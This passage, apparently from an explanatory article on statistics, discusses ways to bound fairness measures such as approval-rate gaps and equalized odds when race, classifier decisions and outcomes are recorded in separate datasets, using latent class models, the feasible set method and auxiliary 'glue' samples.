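The latent class model can represent a relation between race and savings within an occupation, since both may depend on the hidden class, but it has no data to learn that relation from. With one class of high savers and one of low savers, it fits the two datasets equally well if both classes are evenly mixed, if all the high savers belong to group A, or if they all belong to group B. These three solutions have TPR gaps of 0, 0.81 and −0.81. Which one EM finds depends on its initial guesses. This may be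 why the model did badly on sex in the Adult data, where its TPR gap errors were 0.134 and 0.148 when the real gap was about 0.07.

Less extreme failures also occur in real data. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tested the independence assumption on survey questions that the same people had answered. If two answers were independent given a third, 21.2% of people would have given a certain pair of answers, but 28.0% did.

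### Every distribution that fits

Ramineni and colleagues ended their first paper by suggesting that future work examine every joint distribution consistent with the two datasets. They did this a month later, in August 2025, in a second paper with the same main title. They call this approach the feasible set method.

If savings, occupation and ethnicity each have two values, their joint distribution consists of eight probabilities. The two datasets impose six equations on these, which leaves two free to vary. The method tries 100 values of each, giving up to 10,000 distributions, and calculates each group's approval rate under every one. It then reports the smallest, largest and average values of a fairness measure. The paper uses two measures of demographic parity, the gap between approval rates and their ratio.

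The researchers ran 25,000 simulated audits. They drew 1,000 true distributions at random, each with a random classifier, and created 25 pairs of incomplete datasets from each. In 24 of every 25 pairs, they distorted the data so that the two datasets disagreed about the shared variable. The range of possible values contained the true value every time.

This coverage is expected when both datasets describe the same population, because the true distribution is then one of those that fit, and only the spacing of the grid could cause a miss. The same holds if the bank's customers differ from the general population only in their mix of occupations, because the method uses the bank's data only to learn what people in each occupation are like. But the range could miss the true gap if the bank's customers had a different racial mix from other people in the same occupation.

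The ranges were also wide, averaging 0.569 for the gap in approval rates. A range of that width centered on a true gap of 0.10 would run from about −0.18 to 0.38. Ramineni and colleagues put more weight on the average gap over all the distributions that fit, which differed from the true gap by −0.002 on average. But the errors had a standard deviation of 0.151, which is larger than many real gaps. If the random draws favored neither group, always estimating a gap of zero would also give an average error close to zero.

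An auditor can still draw a conclusion from a wide range. In a test on the Adult data with capital gains, marital status and sex, every possible ratio of approval rates was below 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below this threshold as possible evidence of discrimination. The auditor could report this result without assuming anything about how capital gains and sex are related among married or unmarried people.

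The main limit is computational. With five binary variables, two found only in the first dataset, two only in the second and one in both, 18 numbers are free to vary, so trying 100 values of each would mean 10^36 combinations. For a classifier that gives definite answers, the formulas of Kallus and colleagues avoid this search by giving the smallest and largest gaps directly.

### What equalized odds would add

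A range for the approval gap does not reveal whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows how the measures are related. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, and all gaps are group A minus group B, then

approval gap = p_A × TPR gap + (1 − p_A) × FPR gap + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If half of each group is qualified, a TPR gap of 0.40 and an FPR gap of −0.40 cancel out, giving an approval gap of zero. Even an exact value for the approval gap therefore doesn't determine the TPR and FPR gaps.

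The feasible set method would have to include the true outcome as a fourth variable to measure equalized odds. Adding this variable makes the ranges wider and harder to compute. In the savings example, the approval gap must lie between −0.70 and 0.70, because the classifier approves 70 people and the census fixes the size of each group at 100. The TPR gap and the FPR gap can each be anywhere from −1 to 1, because their denominators are also uncertain, as they were with names and addresses.

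With four binary variables, six numbers would be free to vary, and the grid would have 10^12 points. At the 80 milliseconds per 10,000 distributions that Ramineni and colleagues report, a single audit would take about three months. The formulas of Kallus and colleagues don't require this search. With the decision and the outcome swapped, the formulas can also bound how reliable a positive decision is in each group.

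Working with whole distributions would, however, show which TPR and FPR gaps can occur together. In the savings example, a TPR gap of 1 is possible only if group A consists of the 50 qualified high savers and 50 unqualified people. At most 20 of those unqualified people can be high savers, so the FPR gap must lie between −0.40 and 0.40. A map of the possible pairs would show how near or far the classifier could be from equalized odds.

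Better data would narrow the ranges more than better computation. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) recommends collecting "glue", a small sample of people for whom all the variables are known. Its example splits a survey of 4,000 readers into two parts, one recording whether people owned an e-book reader and the other how many hours a week they read. Even with gender, age, work status and income in both parts, the range of possible shares for each combination of answers was about 0.16 to 0.17 wide.

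The bank could estimate the approval gap from a survey of its applicants' occupation, savings and race, because the classifier's decisions depend only on occupation and savings. For equalized odds, the glue must also include loan outcomes, because people of different races with the same occupation and savings might repay at different rates, which would change both the TPR and the FPR. The bank could collect this data by asking some of its existing borrowers their race, but it would still not know which rejected applicants would have repaid.
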